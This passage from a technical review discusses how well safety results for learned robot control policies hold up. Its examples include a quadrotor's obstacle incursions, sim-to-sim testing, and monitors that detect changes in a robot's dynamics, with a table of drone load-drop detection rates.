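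In a separate real flight, the drone visited 12 waypoints in one continuous circuit. It went up to 8 cm into an obstacle on one leg. One failure in 12 legs gives an upper bound of 34% on the failure rate per leg, even if the reviewer treats consecutive legs as independent.

The definition of an incursion also favours the policy. Tan and colleagues measured the distance to an obstacle from the drone's centre of mass, so a drone whose centre passed 1 cm from the surface would count as clear even though its arms would hit. The obstacles were virtual cylinders, approximated by physical objects in the room. "No incursions" therefore means that the drone's centre stayed outside the virtual cylinders.

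The policy also exceeded its training limit in these tests. Tan and colleagues set the limit at 0.35 on their approximation of the highest cost at any step. At a single step, a cost of 0.35 corresponds to a distance of about 26 cm. The average was 0.57 in the large simulated test, 0.86 in Gazebo and 0.84 on the real drone. The policy therefore flew closer to obstacles than the limit was meant to allow, even in the flights without an incursion.

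Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles during training to cover the gap. A margin of 97.1 mm would have covered all 100 Gazebo runs, though by the same calculation up to 3% of further runs could exceed it. A policy trained with larger obstacles would also fly different paths, so the team would have to measure its incursions again.

### What a second simulator can show

A sim-to-sim test lets engineers choose a mismatch and measure its effect precisely, without risk to hardware. In the training simulator, the quadrotor policy collided in 0.44% of 10,240 runs, with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. More runs there would have narrowed that margin but would not have revealed the incursions in Gazebo, which came from different dynamics.

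The quadrotor was vulnerable because its safety margin was small. In the large test, its closest approach was below 18 mm in 5% of runs, and the mean incursion in Gazebo was about the same size. A policy trained with a fixed collision penalty did worse on the task but had no collisions, and its corresponding distance was 665 mm. That margin would probably have been large enough to prevent the same tracking errors from causing incursions.

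A second simulator can also test conditions that are too dangerous for the real machine. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) used one that simulates soil more accurately, because safety limits restricted the size and weight of real obstacles. The policy succeeded in more than 90% of trials both in this simulator and on the real excavator. But the real trials used I-shaped and L-shaped obstacles instead of the logs and rocks used in simulation, so they do not directly confirm the results for the harder obstacles.

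A sim-to-sim test cannot reveal an effect that both simulators omit. If neither includes a battery, a policy can pass in both and still fail when the real battery's voltage drops. A good result is evidence that the method handles the kind of change the engineers chose, but it does not show that the real system differs from the simulator in the same way.

Failure in a second simulator is not conclusive either. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, point out that simulators solve the equations of motion differently, so parameters fitted for one may not suit another. A policy may therefore fail because of the second simulator's errors. Engineers should find the cause before rejecting the policy or dismissing the result.

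### When an earlier result lapses

Results from real trials apply to the machine as it was on the day of the test. Wear, load and weather later change the dynamics, and even Dejavu's guarantee assumes fixed dynamics, as Tangri and Calliess acknowledge. Waiting for violations is a slow way to notice a change. If the violation rate rises from 1% to 3% of runs, the next violation comes after 33 runs on average, and one violation is weak evidence of a change.

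Monitoring systems therefore compare the predicted next state with the measured one during normal operation. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) signals a change when the prediction error for the observations or the reward is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. If the errors were normally distributed, a robot that acts 50 times a second would cross this threshold about every seven seconds on either measure, even if its dynamics had not changed. A moving average may also follow gradual wear so closely that the error never crosses the threshold. Comparing new errors with those from the original safety trials would avoid this problem.

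*Learning Cross-Coupled and Regime Dependent Dynamics for Aerial Manipulation* (2026) reduces false alarms by averaging errors over time and requiring several measurements to exceed their thresholds together. It also keeps a separate reference model, so that the adaptation an alarm triggers does not affect how the monitor judges later errors. The researchers tested it on a real drone with a robot arm that dropped a load in flight, with ten trials per load:

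| Load dropped | Detected within 0.5 s | False alarm before the drop | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 g | 60% | 10% | 140 ms |
| 300 g | 70% | 0% | 120 ms |
| 400 g | 100% | 20% | 80 ms |
| 500 g | 100% | 10% | 60 ms |

The monitor reacted quickly to large changes but missed many smaller ones. Even a monitor that detects the change in all ten of ten trials could still have a miss rate of up to 26%. *ARCADE* (2025), which updates a dynamics model in flight, was also tested on a real quadrotor that dropped its load. Wear is probably harder to detect than such sudden changes because each day's difference is small.

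Some changes in dynamics appear only when the robot takes a particular action. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions, includes a test that changes the dynamics for only one chosen action. Worn brakes are an example, since a robot can drive normally until it has to stop. A monitor that takes the action into account registers the same error every time the robot brakes, while one that ignores the action registers only an occasional odd movement. Neither can detect the problem before the robot brakes, so engineers may need to schedule brake tests in a safe place.

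The robot also needs a safe response to an alarm. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni, 2026) detects a damaged leg from a four-legged robot's own sensors so that its controller can switch to a three-legged gait. Returning to the baseline policy may not be enough, because its safety record also comes from the old dynamics. An alarm indicates that the dynamics have changed, but not whether the policy still meets its cost limit. The team has to run new trials to find out, and it cannot add the earlier clean trials to the new count.
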